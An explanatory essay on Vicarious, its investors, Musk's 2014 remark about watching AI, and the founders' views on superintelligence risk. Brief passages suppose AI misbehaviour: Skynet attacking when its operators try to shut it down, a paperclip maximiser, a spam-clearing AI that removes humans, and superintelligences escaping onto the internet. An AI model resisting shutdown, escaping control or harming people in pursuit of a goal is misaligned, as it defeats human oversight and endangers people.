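# D. Scott Phoenix, Vicarious's investors and Elon Musk's 2014 remark about keeping an eye on AI

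## Vicarious and the investors Phoenix announced

Vicarious was an artificial intelligence company in the San Francisco Bay Area. D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded it in 2010 to write software that learns and thinks like a person, and in 2022 they sold it to Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its investors included Peter Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and many other wealthy people in technology. Most of them said little in public about why they invested, but Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on a dangerous technology, not to make a return.

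### The founders and their aim

George, who brought the scientific expertise, had co-founded Numenta, an older brain-inspired AI company, while finishing a doctorate at Stanford, and had served as its chief technology officer. His co-founders there were Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky, who had earlier run the handheld-computer maker Palm. Phoenix had a background in business and design. He studied computer science and entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania and ran Frogmetrics, a customer-survey company that went through the Y Combinator start-up programme in 2008. He then became entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. An entrepreneur in residence works from a venture firm's offices while deciding what to start next. According to Fifty Years, the investment firm that Phoenix joined after leaving Google, he chose AI because he reasoned that it offered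 humanity more for the effort than any other idea.

Vicarious's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. In an interview with High (2016), *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, Phoenix described it more exactly as a program that would get the same sensory experiences a person has from birth to adulthood and develop the same concepts and abilities. He contrasted this with narrow AI, which does one useful thing. A program could pass Phoenix's test and be no cleverer than an ordinary adult, whereas superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers sometimes blur the two. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 293*, called Vicarious a lab that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence, though the company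 itself spoke of AGI or human-level AI.

Vicarious based its approach on the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, language and movement. In ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* in 2016, Phoenix said the company was looking for the "lift, thrust, and friction of intelligence", the principles a plane shares with a bird. He did not propose to copy the neocortex cell by cell. The company started with vision, and its vision model, the Recursive Cortical Network, was meant to learn from few examples. It is a generative model, which means roughly that it represents how objects give rise to an image and then works back from the image to the objects that best explain it. In Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, Phoenix said that the neocortex consists of one simple circuit repeated many times, and that his company's software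 was built the same way.

Vicarious's first public result, in October 2013, concerned CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs. A CAPTCHA scheme is usually considered broken once an algorithm solves 1% of its puzzles. Vicarious (2013) claimed success rates of up to 90% on the versions used by Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. Phoenix told Popular Science's *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* that ten examples of each letter were enough training. *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs*, in the same magazine, reported that the software failed on the street-number images Google had just added to its system. What the 90% measured is also not quite clear. Some accounts give it as the rate per character, in which case a program would solve an eight-letter puzzle about 43% of the time if its errors were independent, which is still far above 1%.

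Luis von Ahn, one of the computer scientists who devised the CAPTCHA, told the BBC that the result was hard to verify and that sites could respond by distorting the letters more, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Artificial intelligence firm claims to have cracked CAPTCHAs* (2013). He told Forbes that people had made some 50 similar claims since 2003. His complaint about verification was fair, since Vicarious had announced a number without releasing its algorithms. The founders and their colleagues answered it four years later with a peer-reviewed paper in the journal Science, which WGBH's *AI model fundamentally cracks CAPTCHAs, scientists say* (2017) covered that October. Nearly all the famous investors had committed their money long before then, based on a press release and whatever the founders showed them in private.

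In the 2013 release, Phoenix also said that deep neural networks and IBM's Watson, the program that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, worked by "brute force", applying huge amounts of computing to huge amounts of data, while his own system needed very little of either. *The Robots Are Coming*, Clifford's March 2014 report for Entrepreneur on the company's new funding, reprinted the remark. A few weeks later Phoenix told TechCrunch that the field still centred on convolutional neural networks, a technique from the 1980s. His criticism of brute force was reasonable as a point about efficiency, but it was a poor guide to where powerful AI would come from, because the large language models of the 2020s came out of the combination of computing and data that he was dismissing.

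### The money, round by round

Vicarious launched in February 2011. Its first institutional backer was Founders Fund, which had recently housed Phoenix. Founders Fund led the funding round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to The Next Web (2012). *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, a forum post from the year after the launch, lists the other investors: Adam D'Angelo, formerly Facebook's chief technology officer; the venture firm Felicis; and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. The round raised under $10 million, according to a February 2011 Bloomberg TV interview, *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems*. The transcript gives George's partner the surname Brown, but he is almost certainly Phoenix, since the company's own releases name only two founders.

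Vicarious raised $15 million in August 2012 in a Series A, the first of the lettered rounds in which start-ups sell shares to venture investors. Good Ventures (2012) led the round, and Founders Fund invested again. Moskovitz had founded Good Ventures as an investment firm whose earnings would go to his charitable foundation, and he joined Vicarious's board.

The round that made Vicarious famous followed in March 2014. It raised $40 million and was led by Formation 8, Lonsdale's venture firm, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial intelligence startup Vicarious grabs $40M from Zuckerberg, Musk, Kutcher, others*. Zuckerberg and Musk also invested, as did the actor Ashton Kutcher through his fund A-Grade Investments, according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm*. Some outlets credited the three men with the whole amount. TheBlaze did so in its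 title, *These Three Big Names Just Put Up $40 Million* (2014), and Lewis wrote in *Facebook, SpaceX CEOs Invest in Artificial Intelligence Company* that the three were investing $40 million. The error probably comes from the Wall Street Journal's *Zuckerberg, Musk Invest in Artificial-Intelligence Company*, which accurately described the three as "joining in a $40 million investment", but the phrase is easy to misread. A summary of the round in Vicarious's own list of press coverage names Formation 8, Zuckerberg, Thiel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, but not Musk. None of these reports gives the size of Musk's stake, which could have been quite small given the number of investors.

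In April 2014 Bezos, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, Janus Friis of Skype and Marc Benioff of Salesforce also invested. Phoenix would not tell TechCrunch how much the four had added, only that it was not "angel-sized", meaning it was more than individuals usually invest in young companies.

Vicarious raised a further $12 million in November 2014, but accounts differ on who invested. Robohub's *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious* (2014) called the Swiss engineering group ABB the sole investor. Shepard's *ABB VC Unit Invests in Vicarious Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reported the head of ABB's venture unit as saying that it put in less than $10 million as one of a group. Shepard's account is more convincing because it relies on the investor's own statement. Samsung and the Indian technology company Wipro had also invested by early 2016.

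Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round in July 2017. Phoenix told VentureBeat that earlier investors had taken part again but refused to name them, so it is unknown whether Musk put in more (*Khosla Ventures leads $50 million investment in Vicarious AI tech*, 2017). In 2016 Phoenix had told ZDNet that any product would be a side effect of the research, and ZDNet estimated that the first full product might not appear until 2031. But a year later he told Axios that Vicarious had always planned to build commercial products and that the new money would allow it to do so (*A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots*, 2017). By March 2020, according to Vicarious (2020), its robot lines were packing and assembling goods for customers in North America, who paid by the number of parts produced.

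The sale came in April 2022. According to Intrinsic's *Mission momentum*, Phoenix and most of the business went to Intrinsic, while George and a smaller group of researchers joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Clark found the split slightly strange. Alphabet did not disclose the price, so it is unclear whether the investors made or lost money.

The published totals grew as follows.

| Date | Total raised | Figure from |
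|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $60 million | VentureBeat |
| November 2014 | $72 million | Robohub, citing Crunchbase |
| March 2016 | $70 million | ZDNet |
| July 2017 | about $120 million | VentureBeat |
| July 2017 | $122 million | Axios |
| July 2017 | $138 million | PitchBook, a financial data firm |
| March 2020 | over $150 million | Vicarious |
| By the 2022 sale | about $250 million | company and press |

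Some of the disagreement is trivial. Adding the rounds of $12 million and $50 million to $60 million gives the $122 million that Axios printed. VentureBeat's *Vicarious raises another $12M for ambitious plan to create human-level intelligence* started from $56 million instead, which gives $118 million, or "approximately $120 million". Neither sum leaves room for a large contribution from Bezos and the three who came with him. Their money may already have been included in the $40 million, or it may explain part of PitchBook's higher figure. The roughly $100 million that arrived between March 2020 and the sale is harder to explain, because none of the rounds described above covers it.

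The investors usually named alongside the $250 million figure joined in 2014, when the total was around $70 million.

### How Phoenix used the names

Phoenix was discreet about Vicarious's investors at first. In 2012 he said only that he and George were honoured to have investors "who share our deepest values". In March 2014 he spoke openly to the Wall Street Journal about the company's goal, saying that if you translate the neocortex into code, "you have a computer that thinks like a person", one that "doesn't have to eat or sleep". He confirmed to Clifford that Formation 8 had invested, but would not comment on whether Musk was involved, although the Journal had already named Musk in its headline. Musk and Kutcher also declined to comment, according to The Washington Times (2014), so Phoenix may have been respecting their wishes.

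By 2016, descriptions of Vicarious put its investors first. High's article names four of them in its title. The blurb for a podcast that May, This Week in Startups' *Vicarious' Scott Phoenix on AI & race to unlock human brain* (2016), uses Musk, Zuckerberg and Thiel to attract listeners. Vicarious's home page later listed Bezos, Musk and Zuckerberg first among its backers. It also charted the company's path to human-level AI beneath the paths of SpaceX, which Musk founded, Amazon, which Bezos founded, and Microsoft. Since the sale, Phoenix's biography in Intrinsic's *D. Scott Phoenix* has given the $250 million and named six investors, with Musk second. The Fifty Years announcement gives much the same information.

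Metis Strategy's *Scott Phoenix, Co-Founder of Vicarious* (2016) lists how he won over investors among the topics of his podcast with High. His explanations in print are short and change little over the years. In the 2011 television interview, the host asked whether the interest from so many Facebook people meant that the software had a use in social networking. The co-founder, almost certainly Phoenix, thought it did, since it could make sense of the photographs that users post, but he doubted that this was why they had invested. He thought it had more to do with a passion for technology that could bring "transformative change". In 2014 the pitch was that people were still doing "a lot of things that computers should be able to do". In 2016 he told ZDNet that his backers understood AI to be the next fundamental technology, bigger than the car, the telephone or the personal computer. All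 three answers are about how much the technology could achieve, and none mentions danger.

George gave a more practical reason in the same 2011 interview, saying that the timing was right and that five or ten years earlier nobody would have opened the door to them. This is hard to reconcile with the later account from Fifty Years, in which no one was funding AI companies when Phoenix began.

### What the other backers said

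The industrial and venture investors gave predictable reasons for investing. ABB makes robots, and Girish Nadkarni, the head of its venture unit, saw great opportunities in combining them with AI. In Vicarious's announcement of the 2017 round, Khosla argued that robots had been dexterous enough for a decade and that expensive hand-coded software was holding them back. Thiel's endorsement, in the 2012 release, was more general. He said Vicarious was bringing closer a future in which computers "perceive, imagine, and reason just like humans". Facebook would say only that Zuckerberg's stake was personal, which separated it from Facebook's own AI research.

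Moskovitz, of Good Ventures, expected the technology to improve every life and change every industry, and thought that even the intermediate steps would be valuable. Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation, added that it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world", and that Phoenix and George shared its mission to help humanity thrive. Of the reasons these investors gave, only hers concerns who builds the technology, and in that respect it is the closest to Musk's. But Good Ventures could also formally oversee the work, because Moskovitz sat on the board. Vicarious's home page lists Moskovitz, Khosla and two professors, Bruno Olshausen and Alan Yuille, as its directors and advisers, and Musk only as an investor.

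## Musk's CNBC interview of June 2014

On 17 June 2014, three months after Vicarious's $40 million round, Elon Musk explained on CNBC's *Closing Bell* why he had invested in the company. He was on the show because CNBC had put his rocket company, SpaceX, first on its yearly list of disruptive businesses, and most of the interview was about rockets, Tesla's cars and SolarCity's solar panels. thinc.blog's *Elon Musk Interview* (2014) puts the comments on AI 15 minutes into the video. The exchange is short, and Musk's answers surprised the two interviewers, Kelly Evans and Julia Boorstin.

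### What Musk said

Boorstin remarked that Musk invested in almost nothing except his own companies. Musk agreed that he was "not really an investor" and said that the only public shares he owned were in Tesla and SolarCity. Boorstin replied that he had just invested in Vicarious and asked what it was. Musk did not describe it, but added that he had also invested in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, before Google bought it earlier that year. He said he had not done this "from the standpoint of actually trying to make any investment return". He liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", since he thought there was potentially a dangerous outcome, "and we need to", at which point Evans interrupted to ask how it was dangerous.

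Musk said that there had been movies about this, like *The Terminator*, in which a military AI called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity. Evans objected that those were movies, and asked which dangers Musk could actually do something about. "I don't know," Musk said. Boorstin then asked again why he had invested and what Vicarious did. He answered that the company called its work "recursive cortical networks" and that this was "essentially emulating the human brain". This description was loose, because Phoenix did not propose to copy the brain. Anyone who had read the company's publicity would already have known everything in Musk's answer.

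Boorstin suggested that Musk wanted the technology to serve good and not "Terminator-like evil". Musk said yes, but made a slightly different point, that the people who built the AI in the film had not expected it to turn out as it did. He compared this to the Monty Python line "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition." He said you had to be careful and began, "you want to make sure that", but Evans cut in again to remark on the irony of someone like Musk worrying about technology.

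Asked next what AI could be used for, Musk again said he did not know, according to TheBlaze's *Why Billionaire Elon Musk Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence* (2014), but that some of the possible results were "scary" and people ought to aim for good ones. When Evans proposed escaping to Mars if there was no other option, Musk said, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly."

Musk twice began to say what people ought to do ("we need to" and "you want to make sure that"), and both times Evans spoke before he could finish. It is therefore hard to tell whether Musk had a plan for using whatever he saw at Vicarious. His one complete answer on the point was that he did not know what could be done, and he was probably being candid.

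### The wording and the headlines

CNBC issued a transcript that is close but "does not exactly match Musk's words," according to Universe Today. Several outlets relied instead on an extract in Business Insider. One of them, Consumerist, supposed in *Elon Musk Cites 'Terminator' As A Reason To "Keep An Eye On" Artificial Intelligence* that CNBC had cut the AI passage from its video, but the writer may have watched a shorter clip than thinc.blog did.

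Most of the differences between the published versions are small. The Verge's story, which techyes' *Elon Musk is worried that AI research could produce a real-life Terminator* reproduces, has "a potential dangerous outcome" where others have "potentially a dangerous outcome". A larger difference is in Evans's remark about irony. In Pacific Standard's *Should We Be Worried About Artificial Intelligence, Um, Turning on Us?* she tells Musk that he is worried about advances "that you aren't aware of", whereas another transcript has "that you are aware of". The first version fits the idea of investing to see what others are building out of sight, but the words are Evans's, and Musk replied only "Yeah."

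Editors changed the meaning more when they joined his answers together. Manchester University's *Worries Musk*, compiled from stories including one that Alex Hern wrote the day after the interview, presents his remarks about a dangerous outcome, the movies and scary outcomes as one continuous statement. Fortune (2017) put the remarks about the movies and the scary outcomes side by side. Both versions omit the questions in between and his admission that he did not know what to do. They make his remarks sound like a prepared warning with *The Terminator* as the main evidence. In October 2014 CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, described the investment as a way to keep an eye on AI "risks". Musk had said only that he wanted to see what was going on with AI, although he gave the danger as his reason.

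The headlines focused on the *Terminator* reference. Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, said he feared a "'Terminator'-like catastrophe", and BGR's *Elon Musk* said people should fear "Terminator-style" AI. More plausibly, The Verge's reporter thought that Musk "obviously wasn't being entirely serious", though his call for caution seemed genuine. Emerj, in a catalogue of everything Musk had said in public about AI risk up to 2017, also took the film reference as partly a joke and noted a similar one from earlier. In an April 2014 conversation with Musk, the investor Steve Jurvetson had mentioned that SpaceX's data centre had "Cyberdyne Systems", named after the fictional company that creates Skynet.

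The companies named in coverage of the remark varied by outlet and year. Weiss and TheBlaze named both Vicarious and DeepMind. Consumerist, BGR and Pacific Standard named only Vicarious, which is understandable because Boorstin had asked about Vicarious and DeepMind no longer had outside shareholders. By 2017, outlets had begun to leave out Vicarious. Fortune used the CNBC remark to explain Musk's investment in DeepMind, and Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), summarising a Vanity Fair profile, said that he had invested in DeepMind to keep a "wary eye" on it. The same summary presents Mars as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turns on humanity, although Musk had said on CNBC that AI would follow people there.

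### Whether a stake lets an investor watch or steer

In October 2014, Kramer wrote in *Elon Musk* that it might seem odd for Musk to be investing in AI at all, and quoted the CNBC remark as the explanation. Whether the explanation works depends on what a shareholder without a controlling stake can find out and change.

The purchase agreement usually sets out the rights of an investor with a small share of a private start-up. These often include receiving regular accounts and sometimes questioning the managers. They rarely include access to source code or experimental results, though founders may show a friendly investor much more than the agreement requires. Shareholders also vote on some large decisions, such as a sale, but the others can outvote a small shareholder. A board seat gives an investor better access and more influence. Dustin Moskovitz had one at Vicarious, but Musk apparently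 did not. The terms of Musk's investment are not public.

DeepMind is the better test, because more is known about what happened there. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson told the story in an extract in Readly's *The control key* (2023). When DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis visited Musk's rocket factory, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness in the event of a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind "as a way to monitor what it was doing". The conversation that alarmed Musk therefore came before his investment, and he did not need to own shares to have it.

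The stake did not give him much control either. In 2013 Musk quarrelled with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, over whether AI could replace humans, and soon afterwards urged Hassabis not to sell to Google. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, according to Fortune (2023), citing Isaacson. Google still bought DeepMind in 2014 for $500 million. The sale ended Musk's position as a shareholder and any view of the company the shares had given him. Eight years later, Intrinsic and DeepMind divided Vicarious between them, so both companies that Musk told CNBC he was watching ended up under Google's parent company, Alphabet.

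Soon after the interview, readers of an online forum much concerned with AI risk raised several objections. One was that DeepMind did ordinary AI research and no safety engineering. If Musk's money paid for that research, his private worries did nothing to make it safer, and the investment might bring the danger closer. Vicarious, however, had many wealthy backers and would very likely have raised its $40 million without him, so his money probably sped the work up very little. But such a small stake would also be too small to steer the work, which weakens the case for investing. The company later displayed Musk's name prominently, so his name may have been worth more to Vicarious than his money.

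Another commenter could not see how investing would help anyone keep an eye on AI, but conceded that DeepMind and Vicarious might give investors information that they withheld from others. This is the most plausible defence of Musk's investment. Vicarious was secretive and did not publish its peer-reviewed paper on CAPTCHAs until 2017. In 2014, there were few ways to learn how much progress the company had made other than working there or investing.

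There is no public evidence that Musk learned anything technical from Vicarious or changed anything it did. On CNBC he described its work in a sentence. That October he told a Vanity Fair conference that machine intelligence was advancing much faster than almost anyone realised, "even within Silicon Valley", which could reflect something he had seen in private. He later wrote that the leading AI companies took safety seriously, which also suggests some contact with them. Neither statement shows that the information came from Vicarious, and DeepMind is at least as likely a source. The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that he learned nothing from Vicarious, since founders seldom publish what they tell their investors. Any influence he had on the company would be a little easier to detect, because it should have left some trace in what the company did.

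Forum members also argued about *The Terminator*. Several thought it a bad model of the risk because it encourages the idea that an AI would attack people out of malice. One commenter had dismissed the subject because he had heard only bad arguments of that sort, but changed his mind when he learned about the paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything else in the world, including people, to make more of them. Forum members worried that a careless comparison by someone as famous as Musk would lead other intelligent people to dismiss the subject too.

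Others replied that Musk had been talking about unforeseen harm and had no particular danger in mind. His words support them. When Boorstin suggested "Terminator-like evil", he talked about builders who had not expected the result, and he made the same point with his joke about the Inquisition. One defender added that Skynet is not really a conventional villain, since it attacks when its operators try to switch it off, as a machine might if it needed to keep running to achieve its goal.

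Musk's later comments are closer to the paperclip argument than to the film. At the same Vanity Fair event he imagined a superintelligence that was told to get rid of spam email and concluded that the best way was to get rid of humans. In September 2015 he told CNN Money that a walking, talking robot would at least be obvious, and that the less obvious danger was a huge bank of servers "in a dark vault somewhere". Emerj's catalogue includes both remarks. They do not quite settle what he meant in June 2014, because he may have picked up the argument from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he recommended that August.

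A more hopeful commenter thought the interview had moved the debate from whether AI was dangerous to which organisation could best prevent unsafe AI, and that a report comparing Vicarious and DeepMind with a safety research institute might do some good if it reached Musk. This was optimistic about the interview's effect on the debate, since both interviewers treated the danger as a curiosity and Emerj found that the remarks drew little attention at the time. The commenter was much closer to right about Musk himself, who funded safety research next.

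### From watching to building

Musk joined CSER's advisory board around the time of the interview. In the October 2014 talk at MIT in which he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", he said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at national and international level. Unlike a small shareholder, a regulator can demand information and forbid things. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, announced that he was giving $10 million for research on AI safety. The grant was twice what he had put into DeepMind, and it avoided the objection that he was funding the technology he feared. That March he told a forum in China that people should put vastly more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI.

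Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015 and put in about $38 million, according to PBS (2026). He explained why in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told the jury that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he traced the idea of a non-profit to conversations with Page that left him doubtful about Google, which then led the field with DeepMind. Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting human survival ahead of AI's. On this account, keeping an eye on the field had shown Musk a concentration of power that he could not change just by watching. He also brought up *The Terminator* again, this time with *Star Trek* as the good outcome, according to Fortune (2026). Vicarious does not appear to have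 featured in his testimony.

OpenAI's lawyers gave the jury the less flattering explanation that what Musk cared about was "Elon Musk being at the top". The explanation does not fit his investment in Vicarious very well, because he took a minority stake and no board seat, but it fits his later career better.

Mark Zuckerberg had invested in Vicarious in the same round as Musk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the profit-driven companies that Page, Sergey Brin and Zuckerberg controlled. Musk and Zuckerberg's disagreement became public in July 2017, when Zuckerberg, answering questions in a live Facebook broadcast, said that he did not understand people who talked up doomsday scenarios about AI and called doing so "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's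 understanding of the subject was "limited". As far as anyone has reported, both men still held shares in Vicarious. If the company was giving its investors a privileged view of AI's dangers, that had not brought the two men closer to agreement. Their quarrel also shows that one can infer little about an investor's views on risk from the fact that he invested.

Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and SpaceX acquired it in February 2026. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he argued in court that AI could end up "killing us all" unless people seeking a profit had no hand in it, but then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit. Under cross-examination he said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applies to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial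 Commitment to OpenAI*. He maintained that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies as such, only to turning a non-profit into one. In 2014 he had distinguished himself from ordinary investors by his lack of interest in a return, a claim he could no longer make about his main AI business.

The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Musk has said he will appeal. In July he told The Economist's editor that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's dominance and that this had sped up the race, partly because some of OpenAI's staff had left to found Anthropic, now one of its main rivals. He said that every path in AI now leads towards faster development. He thus came close to conceding the forum commenter's 2014 point about DeepMind and Vicarious, though he was talking about a far larger intervention than a minority stake.

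*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) summarised the same interview, in which he proposed giving the leading AI companies a week or two to evaluate one another's models before release, arguing that checks by a rival would keep each of them honest. This is still a plan for keeping an eye on AI, but the evaluators would examine the system directly and would not have to finance a competitor to see it.

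## The founders' answers on superintelligence, 2015 and 2016

Seven months after Musk's CNBC interview, a Popular Science writer asked Vicarious what it was doing about the danger Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on. Phoenix and George both replied. Later in 2015, George wrote an essay on why he thought fears of runaway AI were misplaced. His arguments are specific enough to check against what has happened since.

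### The Popular Science exchange

Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* appeared in January 2015, days after Gates had joined Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in expressing concern about superintelligence. Its writer thought the concern was groundless and asked several AI researchers for their views. They included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning.

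Vicarious interested the writer because Musk had used it to follow the field. The article quotes the CNBC remark and then a written statement in which Musk said that the leading AI companies had taken "great steps to ensure safety". He wrote that they "recognize the danger" but believe they can control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet. "That remains to be seen," he added. The writer therefore asked Vicarious how much time and money it spent on "safeguarding against the creation of superintelligence".

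The archived text of the article lacks both founders' quotations, so Phoenix's exact answer is uncertain. The writer, who was arguing that the whole worry was foolish, concluded that Vicarious "isn't doing anything about superintelligence" and that the subject is "simply not on their radar". Phoenix's reply may have been less dismissive than this verdict suggests, since other people have cited the same article as evidence that he advocates safe AI. According to a line in large type above the founders' replies, artificial superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident". The line is unattributed but probably comes from one of the founders.

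The question was also ambiguous. A company like Vicarious, which was trying to build human-level AI, could test its software carefully and still truthfully reply that it did nothing to stop anyone from creating superintelligence.

If the writer read Phoenix correctly, Musk's claim about the leading AI companies did not apply to Vicarious, one of the two companies he had told CNBC he was watching. The writer asked which companies Musk could have meant, and DeepMind is the obvious candidate. According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg wrote his doctoral dissertation on machine superintelligence, and the founders made an AI ethics board a condition of joining Google.

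The post was partly a reply to a Popular Science writer who had said that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them. It lists well-known researchers who were worried, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. The blogger also thought the two camps were closer than the press made them look. Sceptics kept arguing that human-level AI was a long way off and that banning AI research would be idiotic, and the leading worried researchers accepted both points. By the blogger's account, both camps also agreed that a few bright people should start on the early parts of the problem and that nobody should panic.

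### The open letter both founders signed

That same month Phoenix and George signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit through which Musk was funding safety research. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 8,000, called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document set out short-term research priorities in AI's economic effects, law and ethics, and the computer science of reliable systems, and longer-term ones in keeping control of much more capable AI.

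Some of the press made the letter sound more drastic than it was. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, described it as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control. Korbonits, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a blog post from the same year, more accurately called it "neither alarmist nor reactionary". Signing did not commit anyone to spend time or money on the problem.

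So the founders could sign the letter and also tell a journalist that they were doing little about superintelligence. LeCun and Bengio signed it too, though the Popular Science article describes both as thinking the fears exaggerated. Bengio later changed his mind and became one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. In *The AI Wars*, the institute's account of the year, Conn (2015) says that few AI researchers were worried about safety when 2015 began, and that this "changed quickly". The institute had a motive to think so because it had organised the letter, and signing the letter is weak evidence that a researcher was worried.

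The letter is evidence against taking "not on their radar" literally. George later wrote that he and his colleagues had "contributed" to the letter and the research document, so they had at least come across the subject. More likely, they had thought about superintelligence and judged it too early to work on, which is the position George took in his essay.

### George's essay

The World Economic Forum published the essay as *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all*. Fortune reprinted it in January 2016, when George was taking part in the Forum's annual meeting in Davos, under a more optimistic headline, *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World ‘Thrive’* (George, 2016). The reprint begins with a Hollywood-style story in which someone asks a robot to dry up some spilled water and the robot does not stop until it has dried up the oceans.

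He gives four reasons for not worrying about such things:

- AGI will arrive slowly, over many years.
- The steps towards it will be public.
- A robot clever enough to dry up the oceans would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why that would be a problem.
- Researchers will have to give computers common sense before they can build AGI at all.

George acknowledged that AI had risks. His main example was robots taking people's jobs, and he agreed with economists who wanted government schemes to reduce the harm. He listed legal frameworks for self-driving cars and methods of verifying software as useful research topics. He also wrote that Vicarious and other laboratories took the risks and benefits "into careful consideration", but he named no person, budget or procedure at Vicarious devoted to this. Popular Science's question about time and resources therefore still had no public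 answer.

He treated the benefits and dangers of superintelligence inconsistently. He wrote that superintelligent AI could address climate change and cure diseases. A system able to do that would have enormous power over the physical world, and it is hard to see why one should take that power seriously when considering its benefits but dismiss its dangers as Hollywood fiction.

### Whether AGI would come slowly

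In 2015 George thought that Siri, Watson and self-driving cars had reached about the level of our reptilian ancestors, and that learning and reasoning like a human were "many years and fundamental discoveries away". Most researchers would have agreed that this was many years away. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reports a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which AI researchers on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. About 75% thought superintelligence would follow within thirty years. People who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond, which would make the dates too early.

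Even experts have a poor record with forecasts of this kind. Russell liked to point out that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after the physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed atomic energy.

The best recent measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, that length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

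AI may also be speeding up its own development. In the same month, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the difference.

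George's reply to all this is that these systems are not AGI. He has since compared large language models to airships, which did well until aeroplanes overtook them. METR's results give him some support. Models did worst where success is hard to check automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If good judgment requires one of George's fundamental discoveries, AGI in his sense could still be some way off.

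But George was using slowness to argue that there was no urgent need to control AI. For that argument, whether current systems count as AGI matters less than whether people have time to notice a problem and act on it. Even gradual progress can leave them too little time. If the trend in METR's tasks continues, a government that takes two years to pass a law will be applying it to systems that can do tasks a hundred times as long as those its drafters had in mind.

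### Whether the milestones would be public

George expected companies to share and celebrate each step towards AGI because it would interest the public and be worth money. His examples were a robot that could treat Ebola patients and one that could clean up nuclear waste at Fukushima.

Vicarious's own record was already mixed. For four years after it announced its CAPTCHA result, outsiders knew the company had reached a milestone but could not tell how it had done so or how much the milestone mattered.

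On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a much more serious finding in the same way. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had been consulting it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had good reason, since defenders need time to move to newer standards without these weaknesses. George was right that the public would hear about such a milestone, but it heard later than the companies and the government, and without the details that would let outsiders judge how capable the models are.

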